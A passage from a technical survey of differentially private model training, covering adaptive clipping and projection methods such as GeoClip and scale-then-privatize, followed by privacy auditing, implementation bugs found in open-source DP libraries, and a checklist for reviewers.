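Tsfadia gives a second pair of bounds that add up all the singular values beyond the kth. The sufficient number of records then grows with √d instead of d, but a long tail of small values can make the sum large. For example, 10,000 values that are each a thousandth of s_k together count as a ratio of 0.1, which raises the sufficient number for k = 10 to about 10,000 records.

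Gradients with a few large singular values and a long tail may be far from meeting these conditions. Tsfadia tested the method on averaging points close to a small subspace, where it beat the noisy-matrix approach in high dimensions, but did not test it on training a neural network. Zhou and colleagues chose public data partly because the subspace error of existing private methods grew with √d, which would bring back the dependence on model size that projection is meant to remove.

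### Learning scales from earlier noisy gradients

Noisy gradients from earlier steps are already private, so the training algorithm can use them to estimate how much each coordinate varies. *AdaCliP* (Pichapati, Suresh and colleagues, 2019) uses such estimates to give each coordinate its own scale. It subtracts an estimated mean aᵢ from coordinate i of each gradient and divides by a scale bᵢ. It then clips the whole vector to length 1, adds noise with standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by bᵢ and adds aᵢ back. Setting every aᵢ to 0 and every bᵢ to C gives ordinary DP-SGD with clipping threshold C.

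Smaller scales reduce the noise but increase clipping. Pichapati and colleagues therefore limit the average squared length of the rescaled gradient to a constant γ and minimise the noise under that limit. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i, the best scale is proportional to √sᵢ, and the squared length of the noise is σ²(Σsᵢ)²/γ. With equal scales it is σ²dΣsᵢ²/γ. Whitening, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, gives the same squared noise length as equal scales.

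Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and 99 others each have a standard deviation of 0.01. In units of σ²/γ, the squared norm of the noise is about 101 with equal scales or whitening, and about 4 with the square-root rule. The square-root rule thus reduces the norm of the noise by a factor of about five at the same ε.

### GeoClip step by step

Scaling each coordinate separately cannot exploit correlations between coordinates. *GeoClip* (Gilani, Tasnim et al., 2025) replaces the scales with a matrix M that also rotates the gradient. Training starts with a = 0 and M equal to the identity matrix, which leaves gradients unchanged. For a batch of fixed size B, each step works as follows.

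1. Compute ω = M(g − a) for each record's gradient g.
2. Shorten ω to length 1 if it is longer.
3. Sum the results, add noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and divide by B.
4. Multiply by M⁻¹ and add a. The result is the noisy gradient g̃, which updates the model.
5. Update the covariance estimate: S ← 0.999·S + 0.001·B(g̃ − a)(g̃ − a)ᵀ.
6. Update the mean: a ← 0.99a + 0.01g̃.
7. Factor S as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are directions and the diagonal of Λ holds their variances λᵢ. Keep each λᵢ between two fixed limits, h₁ and h₂, and set

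M = (γ / Σ√λᵢ)^(1/2) · Λ^(−1/4) Uᵀ.

Gilani and colleagues set γ to 1. Suppose the gradients vary along two directions, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. Then Σ√λᵢ is 5, and M multiplies the first direction by 0.22 and the second by 0.45. A gradient of (4, 1) becomes (0.89, 0.45), which has length 1, so the code does not clip it.

Undoing the scaling gives noise of 4.5σ in the first direction and 2.2σ in the second. Ordinary clipping would need a threshold of 4.1 to leave the same gradient unclipped, and would add noise of 4.1σ in both directions. The total squared noise is 25σ² with GeoClip and 34σ² with ordinary clipping.

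GeoClip's rotation reduces the noise when coordinates are correlated. For two coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the squared noise is 4σ² under AdaCliP's rule. GeoClip rotates them into their sum and difference, which have standard deviations of 1.41 and 0.1, and the squared noise falls to 2.3σ².

M and a depend only on earlier noisy gradients, so one record still changes the sum in step 3 by at most 1, and multiplying by M⁻¹ is post-processing. GeoClip therefore has the same ε as DP-SGD at the same noise multiplier, as long as B is a public constant.

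### How noise limits the estimate

GeoClip's covariance estimate also picks up the added noise, and in larger models this can take over. In direction i, the noise adds (σ²/B) · √λᵢ · Σ√λⱼ to the variance in step 5. The estimate can settle only if √λᵢ is at least (σ²/B) · Σ√λⱼ in every direction. Adding this up over all d directions gives the condition

dσ²/B ≤ 1.

With σ = 1 and a batch of 1,024, the estimated variances grow until they reach the upper limit h₂ if the model has more than 1,024 parameters. If they all reach it, GeoClip rescales every direction equally and becomes ordinary clipping around the mean a, with a threshold of √(d·h₂).

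Gilani and colleagues tested the full method on models with between 11 and 510 parameters. When they trained the last layer of a Fashion-MNIST classifier at ε = 0.6, GeoClip reached 73.1%, compared with 71.8% for median clipping and 69.4% for DP-SGD. At ε = 0.67, it detected Android malware with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for DP-SGD. They acknowledge that the method needs tests on more datasets and that h₂ needs tuning.

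For larger models, they keep only the top k directions and update them with an SVD at each step. This SVD does not compromise privacy, because its input is a noisy gradient. But if the code releases each noisy gradient only within those k directions, the centred gradient lies in the current subspace, so the SVD can change the weights of the directions but cannot find new ones. To find new ones, the code would need an occasional noisy gradient in all d dimensions. The largest model in the low-rank tests had 2,570 parameters.

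*DP-MacAdam* (Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut, 2026) applies AdaCliP's scaling to larger networks and combines it with Adam. It uses the same running averages to scale the gradients before clipping and to update the model, and subtracts the known noise variance from its variance estimate. The averages and this correction are computed from noisy gradients and public settings, so the privacy guarantee is again that of DP-SGD.

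On CIFAR-10, with a network of 582,346 parameters, DP-MacAdam reached 55.6% accuracy at ε = 2.45, compared with 54.6% for private Adam and 43.7% for DP-SGD. At ε = 0.66, its accuracy was 48.5%, below private Adam's 49.9%. AdaCliP reached 23.0% and 10.0% in these two settings, but the comparison may be unfair because AdaCliP takes plain gradient steps, like DP-SGD, and ran with a learning rate 100 times lower than DP-SGD's.

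Tasnim and colleagues' method has no clipping threshold, which they present as an advantage, but a programmer with a new dataset may have to tune the upper limit on the variance estimate instead. That limit was 10⁻⁶ for MNIST and 1 for CIFAR-10.

### Rescaling before or after adding noise

Adam rescales gradients by keeping a running average ν of each coordinate's squared gradient and dividing the update by √ν. The simplest private version adds noise to the clipped gradient and passes the result to Adam. *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* (Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta, 2025) compares this with *scale-then-privatize*, which divides each record's gradient by √ν before clipping and adding noise, then undoes the scaling and runs Adam as usual.

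The current ν depends on the current gradients, so scale-then-privatize uses the ν from the previous step, which was computed from noisy gradients. Both versions therefore have the same privacy guarantee.

Adding noise directly to Adam's finished update would require much more noise. Suppose every earlier gradient in some coordinate was zero, and one record now contributes a gradient g. With the usual weight of 0.001 on new values, ν is 0.001g², and dividing g by √ν gives about 32 in absolute value. Neither a smaller g nor a larger batch reduces this value. The record also changes ν in later steps, so its total effect can be larger.

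Ganesh and colleagues fine-tuned TinyBERT, a language model with about 4.4 million parameters, to predict missing words in scientific abstracts. The table shows the average test loss over 30 runs, where lower is better. In the middle column, the noise at each step partly cancels noise from earlier steps. The ε values assume δ = 10⁻⁷ and don't count any extra privacy from random sampling.

| Method | Independent noise, ε = 149 | Correlated noise, ε = 10 | Independent noise, ε = 10 |
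|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DP-SGD | 3.373 | 3.605 | 3.726 |
| Noise, then Adam | 3.251 | 3.493 | 3.697 |
| Noise, then Adam with the noise variance subtracted from ν | 3.223 | 3.492 | 3.727 |
| Separate noise on the squared gradients | 3.433 | 3.520 | 3.823 |
| Scale-then-privatize | 3.097 | 3.423 | 3.659 |

Scaling first did best in every column. The differences far exceed the variation between runs, but Ganesh and colleagues tuned more settings for this method, including its clipping threshold. Without privacy, Adam reached 2.781.

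In another experiment, a non-private version of Adam that used noisy gradients but a noise-free ν did no better than ordinary private Adam, so a more accurate ν is not enough. The noise still has the same size in every coordinate, and dividing by √ν enlarges it where the gradients are small. Scaling the gradients before adding noise gives those coordinates less noise.

The best scale depends on the optimiser that follows. This explains the apparent conflict with AdaCliP's theorem, in which dividing by the full standard deviation was no better than equal scales. The theorem's scales minimise noise in the gradient, but Adam divides that noise by roughly sᵢ before it reaches the model, so the squared noise in the update is proportional to Σ(bᵢ/sᵢ)². Under the same limit on clipping, this sum is smallest when bᵢ is proportional to sᵢ. In the example with 100 coordinates, an accurate ν would make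 the squared noise in the update about 1,000,000 with equal scales, 19,700 with AdaCliP's and 10,000 with full scaling.

The two methods that aim for an unbiased ν did poorly because their estimates can be negative. After subtracting the noise variance, Ganesh and colleagues found negative values in 45% to 50% of coordinates in most rounds. Replacing these with a tiny positive number makes the steps in those coordinates huge, and using a larger number brings back the bias. Adding separate noise to the squares did better than passing noisy gradients to the optimiser in a one-parameter test with AdaGrad, a related optimiser, so a result on a tiny model may not carry over to a large one. Tasnim and colleagues saw a similar failure when they subtracted the noise variance in Adam's update. At ε = 0.66, their CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

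### Drawing the directions at random

Projecting onto random directions requires neither public data nor an estimate. Mulrooney and colleagues do this in DP-GRAPE, their private alternative to GaLore. During the backward pass, DP-GRAPE multiplies each record's gradient for a layer by a random Gaussian matrix. It then clips the projected gradients, adds noise and runs the optimiser. Clipping has to come after the projection because a Gaussian matrix can lengthen a vector.

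Random projection mainly saves memory. For a 1,000 × 1,000 layer and ten directions, each record's gradient shrinks from a million numbers to 10,000, so a batch of 600 needs 6 million numbers instead of 600 million. The private version of GaLore must store the full gradients first, because it has to add noise before its SVD. DP-GRAPE also avoids storing the projection matrix, because the code can recreate it from a random seed. That seed can be public, but the privacy noise must be generated from a separate, secret seed.

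Projecting a noisy gradient onto random directions is a poor way to remove noise, because it removes the same share of the gradient on average. With 25,000 coordinates and 800 random directions, the projection keeps on average about 3% of the squared length of each. Zhou and colleagues tested 800 random directions and found no improvement over DP-SGD for most values of ε. Directions from well-matched public data keep much more of the gradient for the same amount of noise.

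The next table compares the four routes. The extra budget does not include any tuning on private data.

| Route | What touches private data | Extra privacy budget | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | the clipped gradient sum | none | a poor match can be worse than no projection |
| Private measurement | the clipped gradient sum and a separate noisy estimate of the subspace | one release per estimate, such as ε = 0.9 at σ = 5 | needs many records and much memory, or gradients very close to k directions |
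| Earlier noisy gradients | the clipped gradient sum | none | noise can swamp the estimate in large models |
| Random directions | the clipped gradient sum | none | ignores where the gradients point, so it mainly saves memory |

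## Can testing detect these errors in real code?

Testing can show that a program leaks more than its accountant reports, but it cannot rule this out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) cites bugs in many implementations of differential privacy, including DP-SGD. Some of these bugs broke the guarantee completely. Researchers found them by reading code and by running *privacy audits*. In an audit, a tester runs the program many times on two neighbouring datasets and tries to tell from each output which dataset produced it.

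### From error rates to a lower bound

An audit uses the limit on an adversary's true and false positive rates, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, in reverse. Rearranging it gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose a tester detects the extra record in 20% of the runs that include it and wrongly reports it in 1% of the runs that don't. The true ε is then at least ln(20), or about 3. If the accountant computed ε = 1, the program has a bug or its privacy proof is wrong.

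These rates are estimates, so the tester has to allow for chance. If the 20% and 1% come from 1,000 runs on each dataset, a standard confidence interval puts the TPR above 17.6% and the FPR below 1.8%. The lower bound falls to about 2.3, with 95% confidence.

The number of runs also limits what an audit can find. Even if a program has no privacy at all and the tester guesses correctly in all 2,000 runs, the FPR could still be as high as 0.37%, so the lower bound on ε is only about 5.6.

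### The audit of backpropagation clipping

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited the public code for a method called backpropagation clipping. The code trained a model to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21, which beat the previous state of the art by a factor of 30.

The auditors took an image from the MNIST test set, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard in one corner. They then trained 100,000 models on the usual 60,000 training images and another 100,000 with this image added. If a model's loss on the image was below 2.64, they guessed that it had been trained on the image. This guess was right for 4,922 of the models trained on the image and wrong for 174 of the others. At a very strict confidence level, the true positive rate was at least 4.491% and the false positive rate at most 0.274%, so ε was above 2.79.

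Tramèr and colleagues needed so many models only to estimate the size of the violation. They say 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim of 0.21 with 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor.

The cause was a sensitivity set too low by a factor of the batch size. In each layer, backpropagation clipping limits a record's input to length C₁ and the error signal passed back through the layer to length C₂, so the record's gradient has length at most C₁C₂. The code divided this bound by the batch size, which would be correct if it clipped before averaging. But the loss was already an average over the batch, so the error signals had been divided by the batch size before the code clipped them, and a record could still contribute the full C₁C₂.

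The audited run used C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0.01 and a batch size of 4,096. Dividing by the batch size shrinks an error signal of length 1 to 1/4,096, which is too short to be clipped but can produce a gradient 100 times as long as the declared sensitivity. In the worst case, the noise was 4,096 times too small.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest a simple check based on the triangle inequality. If each record contributes at most s, the gradient of a batch of B records cannot be longer than B · s. The check needs only one batch and no extra training, and the faulty code failed it. However, code that clips at the raw median always passes, because it clips every gradient to the current threshold C, so the sum is never longer than B · C.

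### Auditing individual training steps

A tester with access to the code can learn more from each training step than from the finished model. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues add a *canary*, an artificial gradient that equals the clipping threshold in one coordinate and is zero in the others. They compare that coordinate of the noisy sum with and without the canary. After rescaling, a correct step gives draws from N(1, σ²) with the canary and approximately N(0, σ²) without it.

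They also make use of the noise's known shape. If the noise is Gaussian, the two error rates determine the distance between the bell curves, measured in standard deviations:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) + Φ⁻¹(TPR).

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. This distance gives ε for any δ. For the tester who guessed correctly in all 2,000 runs, the bound on ε rises from 5.6 to about 36 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

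Nasr and colleagues then deliberately put bugs into DP-SGD, with a claimed ε of 1.27. In one version, the code clipped the average gradient of the batch instead of each record's gradient. Every test detected the violation. The ordinary tests gave lower bounds on ε below 10, which could suggest that some privacy remained, while the Gaussian test gave a bound above 35. The Gaussian bound assumes the bell-curve shape, which a bug could distort, but the ordinary tests had already rejected 1.27 without this assumption.

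The difference between the tests was clearer for smaller bugs. When the noise was slightly too low, the Gaussian test detected the bug at a true ε of 1.57, but the ordinary tests still missed it at 2.17.

Access to the training steps matters just as much. For a CIFAR-10 model trained correctly at ε = 8, Nasr and colleagues measured an ε of about 7 from the individual steps but only about 1.6 from finished models. If the accountant had wrongly reported ε = 2 for this model, an audit of the finished models would have missed the error. But an audit of the steps will probably miss a bug in how the code samples records, because the canary is in every batch.

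### Auditing in a single run

Nasr and colleagues need only two training runs, but even two can take a lot of compute for a large model. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit DP-SGD in one run. The tester flips a coin to decide whether to include each of many canaries, trains the model once, and then guesses the result of each flip. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε = 1 limits the expected accuracy of these guesses to 73%.

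In *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025) tried a one-run audit on code that divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it, a mistake similar to the one in backpropagation clipping. Their audit detected the violation at every claimed ε they tested, while the 2023 method missed it at the larger values. They gave each canary its own coordinate, so that each guess depended on a separate draw of noise. A program that releases a single noisy number has only one draw, and adding canaries cannot make up for that.

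One-run audits can also fail on programs with no privacy. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) gives the example of a program that takes one bit from each person and publishes whether the number of 1s is odd. Anyone who knows all the other bits can work out the last one, so no finite ε holds. But the tester in a one-run audit doesn't know the other bits, so her guesses are right only half the time. These audits also perform poorly on programs that expose one random record, or that publish the whole dataset but only rarely.

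An audit's lower bound on ε can be loose even for correct DP-SGD. In Keinan and colleagues' experiment with ε = 2, the average lower bound was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight. They warn that a reassuring audit can become a "fig leaf" for an algorithm with poor privacy.

A raw median threshold is hard to audit in one run for the same reason as the odd-or-even program. Suppose a batch has 500 short gradients and up to 1,000 long canaries, with a coin flip deciding whether each canary is included. The median then reveals only whether more than half of the canaries are present. An auditor who uses this to guess every coin flip will be right about 51% of the time, which is consistent with an ε of only 0.05.

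### Why an audit can miss a batch-computed threshold

Running a test more times does not help if the tester chooses the wrong pair of datasets. Auditors often add one extreme record to an ordinary dataset. This works well when the code fails to clip, because a longer gradient then has more influence. It works poorly when the code sets the clipping threshold to the median gradient length. The median depends only on how many gradients lie on each side of it, so adding a gradient of length 1,000 moves it no further than adding one just above the middle. With 500 evenly spread lengths, the threshold changes by about 0.1%.

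A canary in a single coordinate makes the problem harder to detect. The other records' gradients lie mostly in other coordinates, so the test misses their rescaling. The test also measures the noise in only one coordinate, although the evidence of a changed noise level is spread over the whole model.

The tester therefore needs a dataset at the tipping point, such as the one where removing a client changed the sum from 560 to 100. She can build one with equal numbers of short and long gradients plus one deciding record. If training examples with the right gradients are hard to find, she can insert the gradients directly, as Nasr and colleagues do with their canary. She should then subtract the expected sum from the output and measure the noise across all coordinates, much as Wang and colleagues did in their audits.

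Other errors require different test inputs. For an SVD, the tester needs two directions with almost equal singular values. For a rounded batch-size divisor, she needs a dataset size at which the rounding changes. *SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2026) reports a similar case in a method that divides private examples into groups, prompts a language model with each group and adds noise to the average response. The sensitivity it uses is wrong only when there is a single group, so tests with two or more groups would not find the error.

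### Replaying a run on a neighbouring dataset

Cebere and colleagues avoid much of this statistical work by comparing values inside the program. Their three-stage tool, Re:cord-play, needs access to the source code and the random number generator.

1. **Record.** Run the program on a dataset D. At every call to a noise-adding mechanism, save the input, the settings, the output and the state of the random number generator.
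2. **Replay.** Run the program on a neighbouring dataset D′. At every call, return the saved output from the first run instead of a new one, and restore the saved random state.
3. **Compare.** Check that the calls occur in the same order with the same settings, and that each pair of inputs differs by no more than the declared sensitivity.

The saved outputs help separate safe choices from unsafe ones. A value calculated only from constants and earlier noisy outputs must be the same in both runs. If it changes, it depends on the raw data. The developer can mark any value that should stay the same, such as a threshold or the number of loop iterations, and the tool reports any difference.

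Andrew and colleagues' adaptive threshold would pass this test. The replay returns the same noisy count, so the code calculates the same next threshold.

A raw median would fail the test because the tool compares the noise scale, σC, among other settings. In a round with 101 updates of different lengths, removing any of the 51 longest lowers PyTorch's median, so about half of the possible removals would expose the error. Even a 0.1% change fails the comparison, so the tester doesn't need a dataset where one removal changes the median sharply. The removed record must be in the batch, so it helps to set the sampling rate to 1 during the test.

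The test is weaker if the code divides the clipped sum by C and adds noise on a fixed scale. Suppose the update lengths are spread evenly between 0.5C and 1.5C and all the updates point in the same direction. Removing a long update subtracts 1 from the divided sum, but it also lowers the threshold, which increases the short updates' total contribution by about 0.19. The net change is about 0.81, within the declared sensitivity of 1, so the tool would report an error only if the developer had marked C as a value that must not change. A projection matrix needs the same mark. Cebere and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to place these marks by hand and may overlook some.

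The basic tool also assumes that the noise-adding mechanisms are correct. For mechanisms that a developer does not trust, Cebere and colleagues offer a second version that runs each one many times on the two saved inputs, estimates its privacy loss, and combines these losses into a total for the program. This takes less computation than repeating the whole program for every sample.

### What the tool found in 12 libraries

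Cebere and colleagues report 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries. Their cases include the Opacus divisor and the list of classes in Diffprivlib's logistic regression.

Another error is in SmartNoise, a toolkit from Microsoft and the OpenDP project. One of its functions releases the covariance of two columns, a measure of how they vary together. The function creates a cleaned copy of the data with every value limited to a declared range, but then calculates the covariance from the original data. Suppose both columns should lie between 0 and 1, and the table has 199 rows of zeros. Adding a row with 1,000 in both columns changes the covariance by about 5,000, but the change would have been about 0.005 if the code had used the cleaned copy. The testing tool found the error by comparing the inputs to the noise mechanism on two datasets that differed by a large outlier.

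Diffprivlib's linear regression adds up the squared values in each column. One record can add at most the square of whichever bound is further from zero, but the code uses only the lower bound. For ages between 0 and 100, the correct sensitivity is 10,000, but the code calculates 0 and so would add no noise.

Some errors were mathematically simple. MOSTLY AI's engine applied two noisy mechanisms to the same column, each with a privacy loss of ε, but counted only one. In Synthcity, a synthetic data library, one formula could set the noise to zero. The Private-PGM library used too low a value for a sensitivity that the original research code had correctly set to 4. Cebere and colleagues think the error appeared when someone moved the code into the library, so a test run after every change might have caught it.

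They also tested infinities and NaN ("not a number") values. A comparison with NaN is usually false, so a rule that clips a gradient only if its length is greater than C would leave a NaN gradient unchanged. The sum would then become NaN and reveal that the record was present. Opacus had problems with both kinds of input. Google's differential privacy library was the only one they tested that handled both consistently.

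The tool found no violations in JAX Privacy, PipelineDP or the examined parts of OpenDP and Google's library. This result covers only the dataset pairs and code paths tested. Testing stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the 13 violations found in the other libraries are not a full count.

### Building the sensitivity bound into the code

Some libraries prevent these errors by limiting what a programmer can do with private data. OpenDP and Tumult Analytics provide a set of approved operations, track how each one affects sensitivity, and use the result to set the noise. A programmer who uses only these operations cannot treat a raw median as a public threshold.

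The main drawback of these libraries is that existing code must be rewritten to use them. Cebere and colleagues recommend them wherever a project's design allows, but note that many real systems still use custom code because moving a large data pipeline to a new framework takes a lot of work. Their audit of OpenDP covered two algorithms for synthetic data, not neural network training. They did not test Tumult Analytics because their tool cannot yet handle programs that run across many machines.

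Formal verification can go further by proving that a program is private for every pair of neighbouring datasets. The tool CheckDP tries to prove this or find a counterexample. But these systems often require specialised programming languages that few developers know. Xiang and colleagues add that some cannot handle (ε, δ) guarantees or Rényi divergences, and some need manual help with the proof. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* finds that such methods struggle with algorithms as complex as DP-SGD.

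Researchers are extending these methods. *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (2025) addresses the type of noise that DP-SGD uses, and *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) formalizes the theory behind many privacy accountants so that a computer can check it. *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (2026) includes computer-checked proofs that a method for answering many statistical questions is private and accurate. AI may also reduce the work of verification. In *Theory Under Construction*, Young and Bjørner (2026) describe software built by language models that proposes private mechanisms and uses a verifier to accept them or find counterexamples.

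A proof about an algorithm does not cover mistakes in the code that implements it. Backpropagation clipping had a privacy proof, but its code had a bug, which its developers fixed by increasing the noise to match the theory. An organisation can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show, without revealing the data, that it ran the algorithm it described. Someone still has to check that the algorithm itself is private, because an organisation that described clipping at the raw median could use the same kind of proof to show that it had done so.

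### A checklist for reviewers and developers

1. **State the definition of neighbouring datasets** and make sure the sensitivity, the accountant and the treatment of dataset size all match it. Google's accounting library requires the user to choose a definition.
2. **Trace every threshold, projection, weight, divisor and sampling rate to its source.** Any value that depends on other people's raw records needs a new proof or a private replacement.
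3. **Keep private preprocessing separate from the rest of the code.** This makes it easier to see where raw data enters and which values should stay the same between neighbouring datasets.
4. **Check the size of the noise.** Apply the triangle-inequality test to a batch, and measure the noise that the code actually adds.
5. **Replay a training step on neighbouring datasets** with the noisy outputs frozen. Mark every value that should not change, and make sure the differing record is in the batch.
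6. **Test the tipping points.** Include evenly split gradient lengths, nearly equal singular values, dataset sizes where rounding changes, classes with one member, values outside the expected range, infinities and NaN.
7. **Run a statistical audit of individual training steps.** Report the datasets, the number of runs and the largest ε that the audit could have detected.
8. **Repeat the quick tests after every code change**, and do not describe a pass as proof of privacy.
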